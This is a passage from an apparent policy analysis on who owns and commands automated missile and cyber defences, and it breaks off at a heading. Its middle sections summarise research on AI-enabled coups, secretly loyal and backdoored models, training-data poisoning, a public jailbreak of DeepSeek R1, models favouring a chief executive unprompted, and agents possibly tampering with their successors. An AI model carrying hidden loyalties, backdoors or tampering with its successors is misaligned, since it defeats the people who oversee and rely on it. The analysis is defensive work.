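The engagement threshold should follow from the agreed harm of a miss and of a false alarm, but the people who set it also face personal consequences. An air defence commander may lose a career over one missile that hits the capital and suffer much less for a mistaken shot over a remote border. The commander therefore has a reason to set a lower threshold than the government agreed. The manager of a hospital network has a reason to set a higher one than agreed, because doctors complain every time the software locks an account, while nobody complains about an intrusion that goes undiscovered.

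Powerful users can also obtain exemptions. If the software may lock a clerk's account automatically but needs a manager's approval to lock a minister's, the minister gets fewer interruptions and everyone on the network bears the added risk. There may be a good reason for the exemption, such as keeping the minister reachable in a crisis, but the owner should have to record the reason.

To find bias, inspectors should use borderline cases to infer how the system actually weighs missed threats against false alarms, separately for each region, group of users and month. A shift in this weighting may be justified if it follows new intelligence, but it needs an explanation if it follows an embarrassing headline or comes shortly before an election.

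### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Two organisations can use similar machines very differently. Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita (2024) compare Patriot and Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it. The study attributes this bias partly to how an organisation trains its people and designs their work.

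The Army built Patriot's procedures around heavy missile raids, in which a crew might have only seconds to respond. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The Navy gave the captain of an Aegis ship more control over the automation. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how captains choose in advance which kinds of threat the ship may engage automatically, and how crews test and rehearse those settings.

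The Tornado was one of several friendly aircraft that Patriot endangered in 2003. A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a hostile radar lock fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, Patriot was tracking a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Officers ordered the launchers to "ready" while they assessed the track, but a battery was in automatic mode, so the order caused it to fire.

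The Army's habits probably contributed to these deaths, but the comparison with Aegis can't show how much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, with up to 60 Patriot units deployed below them. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with so many encounters, even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown. Aegis ships did not have as many encounters.

Keeping people in charge has not prevented disasters at sea either. The crew of the Vincennes misread an airliner that Aegis was tracking correctly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. An owner's habits affect which mistakes are likely, because an organisation tends to repeat the errors of whichever it trusts, its software or its officers.

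Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, says governments should address the risk that AI could make existing organisational problems worse and erode the expertise people need to challenge a machine. An inspector can look for these problems in exercises by giving crews some wrong recommendations without warning, then recording how many they catch and whether an operator who holds fire is praised or punished afterwards. How often crews agree with the software in normal operation is a poor measure, because the software is usually right.

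### Who trusts the machine too much

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario. Some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers recorded whether the advice changed their answers.

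People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the adviser's competence was described also affected the results.

This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so people who already knew a lot may have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public who had never worked under a unit's discipline or been held responsible for a death.

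Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw images of people and had to decide whether each was an enemy or a civilian. A robot or AI adviser then gave an opinion that was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in more than half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to 50 per cent. The participants were students and online volunteers, so trained crews might do better, but an owner should test its own crews before assuming so.

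The results matter for neutrality because a person in the loop is often the last safeguard against biased software. If operators usually defer to the software, a bias in the protected list or the training data will go uncorrected.

### Whether language models favour countries

Armed forces are starting to use large language models to summarise intelligence and suggest responses. These models refuse requests that their supplier's policy forbids, and they may also give different advice depending on which country is involved.

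Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, using 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied which countries took part in the scenarios. All seven models showed some bias by country. They often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

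Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended significantly more escalation than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of those first three models was Chinese and two were American, so the developer's nationality does not explain the difference.

The gap between countries may exist because the models absorbed a prejudice, or because they learned from history books that the United States intervenes abroad more often. Even the second explanation would be a problem for a neutral defence system, because advice on what a country should do ought to depend on the situation the country faces.

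Other experiments test more directly whether a model takes sides. In *Geopolitical Biases in LLMs* (2025), Mikhail Salnikov and colleagues gave models competing national accounts of historical events and asked which was more accurate. The models often favored particular countries' accounts, and telling them to be unbiased had limited effect. Swapping the country labels on the accounts sometimes changed the models' judgments, even though the content stayed the same.

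This bias can affect network defence through the code that models write. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and found serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of its code when the prompts contained no political terms. When the company told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended effect of the model's political training than deliberate sabotage, but a customer in Tibet would be less secure either way.

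How readily a model escalates also depends on the situation. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because missile defence always involves a deadline.

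None of these experiments tested a deployed defence system. The models worked from written scenarios, without radar data or a commander who could overrule them, and developers have since replaced most of the models with newer versions. The software that assigns interceptors may not use a language model. The results are a good reason to test a model before giving it any part in the decision layer, but an owner can't infer from them which way its own system is biased.

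An owner can test whether a model treats countries differently by taking a real warning report, changing only the country's name and running each version many times. Suppose the model recommends a response in 60 of 100 runs when the launch comes from one country, and in 40 of 100 when it comes from another. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Unless past records justify treating the two launches differently, the model has failed the test. The owner should repeat the test after every update.

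## Finding the attack routes that control creates

Bias can enter a defence system by accident, but people may also take over or misuse the system on purpose. Many of the ways to do this exist because someone controls the system. If an owner can order a battery to fire, update its software or change its protected list, so can anyone who takes the owner's place, and so can an owner who has stopped following the rules.

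Nobody can patch away the attack routes that control creates, because the system needs them to work. An ordinary software flaw is different: it lets someone do what nobody permitted, and the supplier can usually patch it. With a control route, the owner can only limit who uses it, limit how much one person can do with it, and make sure that others would notice its use.

### Listing the routes

To list these routes, an inspector can write down every setting that affects a response, such as the engagement threshold, the map of inhabited places and the software version, and who could currently change each one. The list should include people who have technical access but no authority. For example, a contractor who maintains a database might be able to move a port up the protected list, even though only a minister is allowed to order that change. The inspector then records what damage each change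 could do and who would notice. The results fall under five routes.

| Route | Who could abuse it | Damage | Effect of concentrating or spreading control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for orders | A leader with lawful authority, or an intruder posing as one | The system fires, holds fire or changes its priorities on an improper order | With one owner, one person may be able to misuse it. Requiring several owners to agree prevents that but makes proper orders easier to block. |
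| People who hold credentials | Staff, and anyone who bribes, threatens or robs them | Someone changes the settings, and the logs show an authorised user | Spreading control makes this worse if any one credential is enough. |
| Update channel | A supplier's staff, or intruders in the supplier's network | One fault reaches every unit at once | Concentration makes this worse. Extra owners don't help if they share a supplier. |
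| Data feeds | Whoever runs a radar, a satellite or an intelligence service | The system applies its rules correctly to a false picture | A single feed leaves nothing to compare it with. Extra feeds add ways in but expose disagreements. |
| Training process | A supplier's executives and engineers, or foreign intelligence services | The system behaves normally until a particular situation arises | Concentration makes this worse if one model runs everywhere. Extra developers add more places to attack. |

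Data feeds are easy to overlook as an attack route because the attacker never touches the decision layer. For example, a president who is not allowed to change the engagement threshold could still make the system quicker to fire by exaggerating the intelligence it receives about a coming attack.

The inspector should also distinguish between disabling the system and capturing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can do both, unlike other forms of warfare. Bombing an air-defence battery disables it, but an intruder with its commander's credentials could fire it at airliners.

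### How AI could remove the need for accomplices

The most serious abuse of control would be a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, the need for other people to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them may refuse. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that replaced those soldiers would refuse an illegal order only if someone had designed them to.

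A coup plotter wouldn't need to control the whole military. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a coup as an effort to convince the armed forces that it has already succeeded. Few officers want to fight their colleagues, so most side with whoever seems to be winning. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of an automated force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because having the systems do nothing when authorities disagree looks like the neutral choice.

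The argument is about weapons that need no soldiers and AI that outperforms the best human experts. An automated missile defence could not carry out a coup alone, because interceptors can't occupy a parliament. But it could help one by shooting down aircraft loyal to the government or leaving a rebellious city undefended.

Forethought describes three routes to such a coup. The simplest is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a military rushes to buy robots as tensions with a rival rise, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander in chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody has hidden anything.

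A leader might get an AI model's loyalty without asking for it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading AI models recommended investments for a fictional company. The recommendations leaned towards the chief executive's personal interests, although nobody had told the models to do this. Investment advice is very different from air defence, but the owner of a defence system could run a similar test by checking whether a model's advice changes when it reports to a minister instead of a legislature.

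AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. If AI systems did most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the one after. This might happen years before any military bought the product, so checks at purchase could come too late. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built narrow secret loyalties into small test models and found that checking the training data revealed them better than questioning the models did.

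The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy. A small group could use it to hack weapons the state had already deployed, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software. The group could also build its own weapons in secret, because a fully automated factory has no workers to report it.

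### Objections to the coup argument

Davidson told AXRP that other people's AI wouldn't do much to stop the plot if the government controlled the hardware, because opponents could not load their own software onto the army's robots. It would also fail if the plotters had much better AI than everyone else.

Arms manufacturers have had powerful weapons for generations, but Davidson knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. Davidson attributes this to the need for soldiers to operate the weapons and for several competing companies to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer need soldiers and one company's AI designs most of them. This argument seems right, and it suggests that a government could keep the obstacles in place by buying from several suppliers and leaving people in the chain of command.

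The case against secret loyalty as a threat is stronger, and Davidson concedes much of it. A company would have to hide the loyalty from every test invented later, because a stored copy of the model could expose the plot five years afterwards. The plotters would also need to control hundreds of specialised systems in a military that already looks for foreign spies. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who can give an AI a hidden goal should worry that the AI already has one of its own. Davidson replied that the executive might have better tests than outsiders, but agreed that this would make some companies hesitate.

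A president who demands open loyalty needs none of this secrecy, so open loyalty is the more urgent problem for anyone setting up a defence system today. It is also easier to prevent, because legislators can read the rules on whose orders take priority before they approve the purchase.

Safeguards against coups carry their own risks. In comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, one reader suggested that leaders might use the danger of a coup as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. Another argued that preventing people from seizing power might give AI more opportunity to seize it. The authors replied that this depends on the safeguard. Audits for hidden loyalties, for example, protect against both people and AI seizing power.

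*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone predicting one must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. Forethought's scenarios describe such failures, but they are illustrations and can't show how likely the failures are.

### Attacks on the training process

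An attack on a model's training may leave no suspicious logins or altered code in the finished system. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides these attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker.

Ordinary performance tests should reveal sabotage, but subversion can be much harder to find. Its mildest form is a political bias, which evaluators can detect by asking enough questions. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it detects a particular signal. For example, an armed drone might refuse to attack any vehicle that carries a certain mark. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would look for ways to help the person or group it serves, without waiting for a signal. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this but might be able to soon.

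The main method is to add harmful material to the training data. Anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect from the internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes, and inspectors are unlikely to find so few by sampling. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that let users bypass the safety guardrails of DeepSeek R1. The data for later training stages is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider.

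Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, although terrorists have less chance of success. They also warn that future AI agents might tamper with their own successors. Ordinary criminals are a smaller concern because theft and ransom pay better.

Executives are especially dangerous insiders because they can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence the review afterwards. Forethought goes further and treats the leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of secret loyalties. An owner should take the threats from executives and spies seriously, but they need different defences. Background checks and access limits help against a spy but are less reliable against a chief executive, who may be in charge of them.

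Banerjee and Aarne propose four defences:

- Developers secure the computers and data that they use for training. Several people must approve each new model, and staff regularly compare a digital fingerprint of the running model with the approved version, so that nobody can swap it unnoticed.
- They check the training data for harmful material and record where it came from.
- They examine the finished model's behaviour and internal workings.
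- They monitor and restrict the model in use, in case the other defences have failed.

All four are underdeveloped, and some involve a trade-off between concentrating and spreading control. For example, if a developer splits data filtering between teams, no single insider learns the whole process, but the few people who understand each part become more powerful.

Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to organise trial attacks on AI companies, write voluntary security standards, exchange threat intelligence with developers and fund research. Their model for the trial attacks is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team exposed such serious weaknesses that the exercise helped bring about what became US Cyber Command. The owner of a defence system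 could commission a similar exercise before putting the system into service.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured failure of an update channel was an accident at the security company CrowdStrike, which makes Falcon, a program that detects and blocks intrusions on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that crashed millions of Windows computers.

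CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that required Falcon to examine 21 inputs, although Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of the list in memory. This crashed the whole computer because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the twenty-first position, and CrowdStrike had built the program that checked new rules on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be there. CrowdStrike did not release such rules in stages, so it could not see the damage on a few machines first.

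About 8.5 million devices went down, according to Stanford FSI's *How Microsoft Can Improve Trust Following Global IT Outage*. CyberScoop puts that at about 1 per cent of Windows systems, but the affected machines included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Geller (2026) reports losses of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. CrowdStrike corrected the rules within hours, although some organisations had problems for days. By 29 July about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

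The affected organisations had separate owners, budgets and security staff, but they had all let one supplier change their defences at the same time. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected. Separate ownership therefore protects against a bad update only if the owners use different software or install updates at different times.

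CrowdStrike added the missing checks, began releasing new rules in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. Microsoft now requires other security suppliers to release updates gradually too, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. When an attack is already under way, gradual release leaves the last customers to receive the update exposed for longer. An owner should decide in advance how long to wait in an emergency and who may shorten the wait.

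Microsoft is also redesigning Windows so that security software can run outside the kernel, where a fault like Falcon's would do less damage. In March 2026 Geller found that this work was still at an early stage and could take years. But outside the kernel, security software runs more slowly, may detect malicious programs only after they have started, and is easier for them to disable.

### When another owner adds risk

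The outage is a good reason not to give one supplier access to everything, but every additional owner adds credentials, connections and staff that an attacker could compromise.

Suppose ten people in an agency can each change the engagement threshold, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving in to a bribe or having a password stolen. The chance that attackers compromise at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. The government then adds a second agency with ten people. If either agency can change the threshold alone, attackers have twenty people to try and their chance rises to 18.2 per cent. If both agencies must agree, attackers need someone in each, and their chance falls to about 0.9 per cent.

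Adding a second owner therefore makes a takeover less likely if the system needs that owner's consent, and more likely if that owner can act alone. However, requiring consent makes the system easier to paralyse, because attackers who only want to block a change need just one person in either agency. Their chance of blocking a change is 18.2 per cent. Rules for shared command have to balance the risk of takeover against the risk of paralysis.

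The calculation also assumes that the twenty people's risks are independent. If both agencies use the same login software, one flaw could expose everyone, and requiring the second agency's consent would add almost no protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

The same trade-off applies to AI development. Forethought accepts that a single national project could keep foreign spies out better. But the military would then depend on one provider, and perhaps nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties. Forethought therefore advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

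### Protecting Golden Dome's networks

Golden Dome will have many connections to defend. Army Lt. Gen. John Rafferty said in October 2026 that its commanders could pair any sensor with the best-placed interceptor and direct them from sites across the country, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. If an attack destroyed one command post, another could take over. But the same connections might let an intruder at one radar send false tracks to distant batteries, which would be impossible if each battery used only its own radar.

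Rafferty leads Joint Task Force-Gold, which has about 100 people and is preparing the shield for operations. Its deputy, Col. Kevin Stonerook, told reporters that the task force now also helps defend the missile defence system's networks. It is bringing suppliers and government agencies together as one team, and planned to have initial cyber protection and passive anomaly detection in place by the end of 2026.

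Passive detection flags unusual activity without blocking it, so someone still has to decide how to respond to each alert. It may miss a supplier's faulty update or an improper order from a real commander, because both would arrive through the proper channel. The companies and agencies that protect the network also need some access to it, so an inspector's list of who could change the system should include them.

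## Choosing who owns and commands the system

The choice of owner determines most of the people who could change the system. A government has four main candidates: a single military service or agency, a political office such as a ministry, a command that several services or countries share, and a public body with legal independence from all of them. They differ in how quickly they can act, how much they know, who can hold them responsible, whom they tend to favour and how easily someone could capture them.

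Ownership and command can belong to different bodies. For example, Germany owns its Patriot batteries and pays their crews, but a NATO commander can direct them.

### The case for a single owner

The strongest reason for having one owner is that there is little time to respond. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a base five kilometres wide in five minutes. If one organisation is responsible for the sky over the base and another for the sky beyond the fence, they have to agree on what the drone is, whether it is dangerous and who will respond, and the drone may be gone before they do. A single owner can settle these questions beforehand by setting one engagement threshold and training one crew to use it.

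A single owner is also easier to hold responsible, because legislators know which agency to question after a disaster. If four agencies share the job, each can blame the others. One owner can bring scarce specialists together, and it needs fewer credentials and connections that an attacker could exploit. It can also see the whole protected list, whereas two owners with separate lists may each assume that the other is defending a particular town.

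The drone flights over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia are the usual example of what happens when no one is in charge. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that drones flew over the base on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. By their account, the base detected the drones but couldn't establish their intent, and no one had the authority to act.

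Other accounts mostly agree, except that they describe several agencies with some authority, none of which could deal with a drone for its whole flight. CBS News reports that once the drones left the base's perimeter, the Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration, the FBI and local police had jurisdiction, but no agency was in charge. According to The War Zone's *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border Sought*, the local congressman told a hearing that base officials never received authority to respond.

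The Pentagon's Inspector General found in January 2026 that the problem went well beyond Langley. Army Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* describes major bases left unprotected because officials were confused about which ones the counter-drone policies covered. One was Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where three quarters of the world's F-35 pilots train. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon hadn't designated Luke as a "covered" site, so officials there couldn't use counter-drone equipment to protect training.

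The Pentagon had already tried a partial remedy in November 2024, when it gave Gen. Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), authority to coordinate the agencies' efforts against drones. The Inspector General still found gaps 14 months later. That isn't surprising, because a coordinator can't give a base commander a legal power that the base lacks.

Langley is therefore good evidence for naming one decision-maker for each piece of airspace, who keeps authority over a drone when it crosses the base fence. It is weaker evidence for giving one organisation the whole system, and it isn't evidence that anyone should have fired. Guillot said in October 2024 that an "overwhelming majority" of drone incursions were probably the work of local hobbyists, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If 95 per cent are, a drone with nothing else suspicious about it has at most a 5 per cent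 chance of being hostile. At those odds, even an owner who thinks missing a hostile drone is ten times as bad as firing on a harmless one should hold fire.

### What one owner could not fix at Tower 22

The defences at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, had a single owner when a one-way attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40 on 28 January 2024. Gopalaswamy and Dant treat this as a failure of discrimination, meaning that the defenders didn't tell the hostile drone from a friendly one returning at the same time.

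The Army's investigation suggests that the crew was looking in the wrong place. An unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, while the watch team and its camera were following the friendly drone as it landed, according to a passage quoted in RedState's *Investigation of Drone Attack on US Base in Jordan Reveals Complacency* (2025). Investigators put much of the blame on the operations centre's leaders and crews. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* adds that an air defence system at another American base, 13 miles away in Syria, later shot down a drone.

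Tower 22 might have had such a system too. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, refused a request for one that could shoot down drones. It apparently refused because too few were available and officials considered Tower 22 to be at lower risk than other bases.

The Army ran the base at Tower 22, decided where to send the scarce weapons and trained the crew, and no dispute over jurisdiction delayed anyone. But the Army got the protected list and the watch wrong, and then it investigated itself. Stars and Stripes points out an apparent contradiction in the result, in that investigators faulted the base's leaders for failing to foresee a risk that their superiors had also failed to foresee. So a single owner may be easy for outsiders to blame, but it also has some power to decide which of its own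 people take the blame. Someone outside the owner's chain of command should investigate serious failures.

### How far a political office should go

A president or minister has the best democratic claim to set the rules but is badly placed to apply them minute by minute. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the last hijacked airliner crashed at 10:03. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners some time after 10:10. The order reached the air defence sector for the north-eastern United States at 10:31, but commanders there didn't pass it to the pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Later that month the Pentagon allowed two Air Force generals to order a shootdown themselves if there was no time to reach the president.

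Golden Dome will leave even less time. Guetlein, its manager, said in September 2026 that people could approve everything in peacetime and that the system could become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated. That decision is a good one to give a political office, because it doesn't require assessing individual missiles and it determines how much control everyone else will lose. Elected leaders could specify beforehand what evidence is required to increase automation, who may order the increase and when it expires.

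Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command as a working example of rules written in advance. Its radars can trigger a public warning within seconds without anyone approving it, because people have already written the rules and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The example applies better to alarms than to interceptors, since a false launch can kill people, while a false alarm sends them to a shelter for a few minutes.

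### Agencies that both attack and defend

An agency that breaks into foreign networks and also protects its own country's has a conflict of interest whenever it finds a new software flaw. Suppose it finds one in a router used by both a foreign ministry and hospitals at home. If it tells the manufacturer, the hospitals get a patch, but the agency can no longer use the flaw to get into the ministry. It could instead give the hospitals a firewall rule that blocks attacks using the flaw, but the more firewalls receive the rule, the more likely someone is to work out the flaw from it. The agency may therefore withhold both the report and the rule. An inspector will struggle to find this bias in the automated system's logs, because they won't show a rule that was never written.

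The US National Security Agency (NSA) both intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. After the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, President Barack Obama appointed a review group of five outsiders and former officials. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), the group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also recommended that the NSA's director no longer lead Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks.

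The group reasoned that staff who have found a way into a device may not want anyone to patch it. It added that a successful intrusion produces intelligence that senior managers notice, whereas a year of good defence produces nothing dramatic. These career incentives would bias an agency towards attack even if nobody ever argued about a particular flaw.

Obama kept the two leadership posts together, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive directorate with the one that collected intelligence. Its director, Adm. Michael Rogers, thought that keeping them apart stopped them from sharing knowledge that both needed. He had a point, since people who break into networks learn which defences are hard to get past. But in 2019 the agency set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which suggests that defence had received too little priority after the merger.

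The US government manages the conflict over flaws through a board. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to the board, which includes the CIA and the Defense Department as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. To decide whether to disclose the flaw, members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and what intelligence the government could gather by exploiting it. If they can't agree, they vote. The charter favours disclosure in most cases.

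The process has two weak points. The NSA provides the board's secretariat, and the government can keep a flaw out of the process if it promised secrecy to a foreign partner or a company. Outsiders also can't judge the results. An unclassified report for 2023 said the government disclosed 39 flaws, but didn't give the number it kept secret.

A software flaw that is kept secret can do a lot of harm. The NSA exploited one in Microsoft Windows for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack code in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used that code to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, which no one on the American board represents.

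Britain also keeps attack and defence in one organisation but gives the defenders more say. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which runs the automatic Protective DNS service, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Under the process GCHQ published in 2018, technical experts from across the organisation assess each flaw, and the most difficult cases go to a committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive. GCHQ must reconsider a decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. This is better than leaving the choice to the people who want to use the flaw. However, the chief executive reports to GCHQ's director, who is responsible for both attack and defence.

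Germany separated the two jobs in 1991 by creating the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) as a civilian body under the interior ministry. The office's forerunner had belonged to the foreign intelligence service. But the interior minister also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, so the minister still faces the same conflict.

The question of who should command these systems may be becoming more pressing. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt promised that Germany would strike back at hackers abroad and destroy their infrastructure. The intelligence services and the Federal Criminal Police Office would run these operations together. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports that the Bundestag approved new powers for the security authorities in November 2026.

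Dobrindt's ministry is also planning the "Cyberdome", an automated national cyber defence system. It is based on a security pact that Dobrindt signed with Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in January 2026, according to krone.at's *Deutschland kündigt „Cyberdome“ mit Israel an* (2026). F-NEWS's *Cyberdome*, a critical commentary, outlines how it would work. The BSI would place more sensors in the German states' computer systems to detect anomalies in real time. If the system detected an attack on one bank, it would warn other banks and protect them at once, with as much automation as possible. Antena 3's *Germania va construi „Cyberdome”, un sistem AI de protecție împotriva sabotajelor* reports that the plan also includes mobile police units to defend against drones.

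F-NEWS asks who will decide what counts as an anomaly and who will control the data. The ministry could answer much of this in the detailed plan it was due to produce by the end of 2026. The safest arrangement would give the BSI sole authority over the blocking rules, require it to report every flaw it learns of to the manufacturer, and keep the Cyberdome's data away from the officials who plan counter-attacks.

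### How NORAD shares command

The United States and Canada have defended their airspace together since 1958 through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Under the 2006 NORAD agreement, published by the Government of Canada, the commander and deputy must come from different countries, and both governments must approve each appointment. The commander answers to both governments. By tradition, the commander is American and the deputy is Canadian, according to Canada's Department of National Defence. The deputy takes over when the commander is away, so a Canadian officer can direct American fighters.

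In NORAD, Canada and the United States share operational control, the authority to direct the forces that each has made available. A commander with this control can temporarily move fighters across the border. Each country still administers, disciplines and trains its own forces, and must consent before NORAD moves them permanently. Both governments approve the plans and procedures. Each officer remains subject to national law, and either country can leave with twelve months' notice.

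Each government can therefore refuse an appointment, a plan, a permanent move or the alliance itself. These vetoes can cause trouble in a crisis. The Canadian Encyclopedia notes that formal alerts have needed both governments' consent, which has sometimes made the agreement difficult to carry out. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Prime Minister John Diefenbaker waited two days before putting Canada's forces on the alert level that Washington wanted. The veto slowed the response, but it also meant that Canada's elected government had not completely handed over the decision.

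NORAD's biggest limit is that it doesn't command defence against ballistic missiles. It warns of them, and American national commands decide whether to intercept. The same American general leads both NORAD and NORTHCOM. Glen VanHerck, who held both posts until 2024, explains in Breaking Defense's *Canada is still interested in Golden Dome* (2026) that the general would assess a North Korean missile as NORAD's commander, then "change hats" and engage it under NORTHCOM's authority. If a ship off the coast fired a cruise missile, though, NORAD would handle the engagement, so Canada's share in the decision depends on the kind of missile.

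### How NATO shares command

NATO's arrangement is looser because 32 countries share it. The US president nominates the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American officer, and the other members approve the choice. Members decide which aircraft and batteries to place under NATO command and can restrict how they are used. There is no time for 32 ambassadors to vote while a missile is in flight, so members agree on the rules beforehand and commanders apply them. In September 2025, Dutch F-35s on a NATO mission shot down Russian drones over Poland.

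National governments still decide whether to shoot at a hijacked airliner. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot one down with innocent passengers aboard, and no NATO commander can override that ruling. A shared system can therefore apply different rules on each side of a border. Its software needs data on which country's law applies to each track, as well as where the track is heading.

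Sharing command makes capture harder, since a leader who wanted to misuse the system would have to get orders past foreign officers. It does less to remove bias, because the members negotiate which places to defend, and the one that supplies most of the interceptors has the most bargaining power.

### Canada and Golden Dome

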